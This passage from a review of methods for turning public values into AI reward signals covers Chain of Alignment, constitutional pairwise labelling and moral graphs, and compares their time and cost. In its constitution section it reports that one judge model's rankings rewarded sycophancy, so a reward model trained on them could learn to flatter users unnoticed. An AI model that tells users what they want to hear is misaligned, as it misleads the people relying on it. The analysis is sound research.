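The study's design may explain part of the gain from reflection. Participants labelled the test scenarios after the dialogue, and several said the system's suggestions had changed how they thought about respect. The version without reflection used explanations they had given before this happened, so it may have been predicting views they no longer held. To separate better communication from changed opinions, researchers could also have some participants label scenarios before the dialogue. The second study is also small, and its 12-point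 advantage amounts to about two and a half scenarios per person.

### From public statements to precise rules

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) separates what people want from their predictions about how to get it. In the paper's example, Alice prefers whichever answer she thinks will help a user survive a health crisis. If she misjudges which answer that is, her label goes against what she wants. Under the proposed method, the public therefore sets objectives and experts write rules to achieve them.

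They tested the process on three kinds of mental health question:

1. About 300 Americans discussed which outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid, and which values should limit how it does so. They wrote more than 1,000 statements. GPT-4 turned those with enough support in every demographic group into objectives.
2. Seven mental health experts refined the objectives, and about 300 more people voted on them. An objective needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every group.
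3. The experts wrote 9–27 rules for each kind of question and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective.
4. GPT-4o scored answers from −1 to 1 on each rule. The final reward was a weighted average of these scores.

One objective was to keep users from forming a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. Under the matching rule, the chatbot must never promise that a recommendation will improve symptoms, and must explain that results vary. A grader can check this far more easily than a principle such as "be helpful". On 65 answers, the rewards correlated at 0.841 with the experts' ratings, and in 96.4% of possible pairs of an aligned and a misaligned answer, as rated by the experts, the aligned one received the higher reward. The process scores each answer separately, so it doesn't need pairwise labels.

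This approach handles doubts about facts well. The painkiller rater could ask for a safe dose and leave the figure for an 80-year-old to a pharmacist. Exceptions are more likely to be lost, because an objective that matters to only a few people won't pass the vote. Support for the final sets of objectives was 96–98%, compared with 76% for a mental health policy from an earlier project. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree on aims more easily than on policies. The aims may also have won support because they are broad, since few people would object to helping users avoid impulsive actions.

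The rule weights also carry little information about how much a rule helps or hurts. A rule's weight is the share of experts who think it helps minus the share who think it hurts, averaged over the objectives. If all seven experts think a rule helps slightly with an objective, it scores 1. If five think another rule could save lives and two expect no effect, it scores 0.71. As in the Bradley-Terry model, agreement is used as a proxy for importance. Averaging across rules also lets good behaviour offset bad. An answer that follows four rules and breaks a fifth, all with equal weight, scores 0.6 even if the fifth was about recognising a suicidal user.

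### How a constitution brings pairwise labels back

A written rule doesn't change a model until someone trains the model on it, and Anthropic's constitutional method does this with comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced human labels about harm with a short list of principles, so that developers could change their aims without collecting new labels. The training data are a language model's choices between pairs of answers. Huang and colleagues used the same method, so they turned the public's statements into instructions for producing pairwise labels, which begin "Choose the response that".

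If such a model compares the painkiller answers and picks A, it leaves the same record as the rater did. The developer may also keep the probability the model gave to its choice, but that measures the model's confidence, not the doubts of the people interviewed. Huang and colleagues also left the model to weigh conflicting principles.

Moral graphs could also end up as preference labels. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on theirs, but one method they suggest is to write an answer for each card that applies, then mark answers based on higher-ranked cards as preferred.

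Labels made this way still have an advantage over labels from human raters because the principles remain on file, so a developer can edit one and relabel every pair. Exceptions can also survive if the principles include them and the training prompts contain cases where they apply. However, the labels may not reflect the principles. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) divided Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 behaviours. They had three language models rank answers according to the constitution and score the same answers on 89 of the behaviours. They then calculated how much weight each behaviour had in the rankings.

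The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Yet sycophancy had a positive weight in the rankings by Google's Gemma 3, a weight near zero in Qwen3's, and a negative weight in GPT-OSS's. The positive weight might come from another quality that often accompanies sycophancy. Even so, a reward model trained on Gemma's rankings could learn to reward sycophancy, and its developer might not notice.

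Gaebler and colleagues could see and change the weight. When they penalised sycophancy more heavily, the trained models' ratings of the same poem or argument depended less on whether the user claimed to like it. But adjusting weights requires knowing how much each behaviour matters. Raising the weight on helpfulness made models both more helpful and more harmful, and the constitution doesn't specify where to stop. The painkiller rater's remark that A would be better "even if it were rude and full of typos" could help to set such weights, if it were kept during coding.

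### Time and cost

These methods take more of each person's time than giving a few labels does, but they need fewer people than the size of a preference dataset might suggest.

| Method | People | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | 500 | Median of 15 minutes and about 35,000 tokens of model use each | 85 cards, 100 arrows |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 | 38,252 votes in total | 95 ideas |
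| Chain of Alignment | About 600, plus 7 experts | Two public discussions, plus workshops of up to two hours | 9–27 rules for each kind of question |
| Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment | 30 | 16 minutes on average for respect, 18 for car dilemmas | One reward model per person |

In Blair and colleagues' studies, the same people labelled scenarios and took part in a dialogue, so the two methods can be compared directly. For respect, 30 labels took about 8 minutes and gave 59% accuracy, while the 16-minute dialogue gave 68%. For the car dilemmas, 30 labels took 7 minutes and gave 79%, against 65% for an 18-minute dialogue. At these speeds, the 500 participants in the moral graph trial could have produced roughly 30,000 labels in the time they spent on it, though comparing long written answers would be slower.

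Once rules are written, a language model can apply them far more cheaply than people can supply new labels. Personal dialogues don't offer the same saving, because the model has to read the whole conversation every time it gives a reward. Blair and colleagues warn that this could become too expensive in large-scale training. They suggest having the model write a short program to calculate the reward instead, which would be cheaper but less flexible. The program would be another summary of the conversation, and anything it left out could no longer affect the reward.
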